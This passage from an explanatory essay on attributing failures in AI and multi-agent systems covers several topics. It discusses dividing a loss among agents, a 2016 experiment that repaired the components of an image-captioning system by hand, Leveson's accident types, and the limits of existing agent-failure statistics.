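Applied to a team, the method could divide a loss among several agents instead of attributing all of it to one. Suppose a team starts with a 60 percent chance of success. A planning agent's vague plan lowers it to 40 percent, a programming agent's reading of the plan lowers it to 20 percent, and a testing agent's choice of tests lowers it to zero. Each agent then accounts for a third of the loss.

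Finding the step with the largest drop still would not classify the accident. In Shen and colleagues' runs, 81 percent of these steps were ordinary file reads, which no instruction forbade. A large drop shows where a run went wrong, but an analyst has to find out whether the agent departed from its requirements there.

### Repairing one part of a captioning system

An older experiment repaired whole components instead of single steps. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied a system that wrote captions for photographs using three learned parts:

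1. A visual detector looked at the photograph and listed words for what it saw, each with a score.
2. A language model turned the words into 500 likely captions without seeing the photograph.
3. A reranker compared the captions with the photograph and chose the best one.

The researchers wanted to know which part of the system to improve, but building a better version of each part to find out would have been expensive. Instead, they paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to correct a part's output by hand, fed the corrections back into the system, and let the remaining parts run as usual. Other workers then judged the captions. The table gives the results for 1,000 photographs.

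| What people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three parts | 86.9% |

Correcting the activities made the captions slightly worse, whether or not the objects were also corrected. When only the activities were corrected, the difference was just seven photographs in 1,000 and could be chance, but individual captions show how a correction can make a caption worse. One photograph showed a teddy bear wearing glasses, and the detector had wrongly listed a computer. When people removed the computer from the list, the caption got worse because the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses and described a person instead.

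After that correction, the detector's list was right and the language model favored likely sentences, as its designers had intended, but the combination produced a worse caption. Nushi and colleagues point out that correcting an earlier part can also make the output worse when engineers have tuned a later part to compensate for the earlier part's mistakes. Anthropic had a version of this problem in 2025, when removing a workaround exposed another bug.

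In other photographs, all three parts contributed to the error. One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't there. The detector had suggested "blender" with a fairly low score, the language model had written an implausible sentence containing it, and the reranker had chosen that sentence. No part had a required accuracy, so, as with Uber's classifier, it is hard to say which of them failed.

The experiment also allows a rough test of how much the components affected one another overall. If the repairs worked independently, their combined gain would equal the sum of their separate gains. The detector, language model and reranker repairs gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 percentage points separately, or 27.5 in total. Together they gained 29.1. The difference is small, so helpful and harmful interactions may have largely cancelled out in the average. A designer who looked only at the totals would miss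 individual interactions like the one in the teddy bear example.

The results surprised the system's designers, who had expected improvements to the detector to help most. The full set of corrections cost $1,850. To use the method, people must be able to read and correct each part's output, as they can with agents that exchange messages in English. In the fuel example, a researcher could correct each of the two agents' messages separately and then both together, and would find that either correction alone was enough.

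### How common each type is

None of these studies counts accidents by type. Leveson's claim that interaction accidents are increasing rests on an explanation in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*: since the 1970s, engineers have put computers into nearly every system, connected the parts more tightly, and turned operators into supervisors of automation. These changes make it harder to foresee how the parts will affect one another.

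The article gives a plausible explanation but no count of accidents. To support the related claim that most software losses come from errors in requirements, it cites Leveson's own book and Lutz's 1992 spacecraft study, which cannot show how accidents have changed since then.

Part of the trend away from component failures also comes from Leveson's reluctance to say that software fails. If only the hardware underneath can fail, hardly any loss caused by software counts as a component failure, even when a program does not follow a clear instruction. The share of component failures will then fall by definition as companies replace mechanical parts with software. The trend might look different under the broader definition used here.

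The available counts of AI failures use categories other than these two accident types. Wang and colleagues, for example, sort 72 agent incidents into categories such as acting on the wrong target, which could belong to either type. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a catalogue of 63 incidents from agents in commercial use, covering problems such as endless loops and exhausted budgets. An endless loop may come from a fault in one agent or from two agents that each keep answering the other as instructed.

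MAST's figures are not a reliable measure of how often each problem causes failures in practice, because they come from test tasks and a label does not mean that the problem caused a failure. Sebin and colleagues found repeated steps in more than 90 percent of Kimi-K2's successful runs, often because an agent has to query a system again to see whether a repair has worked. Failed runs averaged between 2.6 and 5.3 failure modes each, depending on the model, and the labels don't show which of them contributed to the failure.

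The figures are not evidence of a trend either. The share of inter-agent misalignment fell from 36.94 percent in the version cited in *Silent Failure* to 32.35 percent in the latest version. But the researchers had also changed the collection of runs and renamed a group, so the fall does not show whether agents had become better at working together.

Establishing a trend would require using the same definitions over several years and measuring how much people used the systems. Suppose investigators found 10 interaction accidents among 50 accidents in one year and 40 among 100 a few years later. The number would have quadrupled and the share doubled. But if people had used the systems ten times as much in the later year, the rate of interaction accidents per use would have fallen by 60 percent.

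Investigators would also have to record what each part was required to do. Databases that rely on press reports will often lack this information, which is missing from the public accounts of Amazon's Kiro and Waymo's remote assistants. It is easier to get for test tasks, which come with written instructions. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang sort coding agents' failures on benchmarks by whether the agent was at fault or the task was defective, for instance because its specification was ambiguous. People who sorted the same failures agreed with a kappa of 0.929, and the best automated method reached 0.833. The paper's categories do not separate component failures from interactions, but the high agreement suggests that people can judge consistently whether a specification was good enough to hold an agent to.
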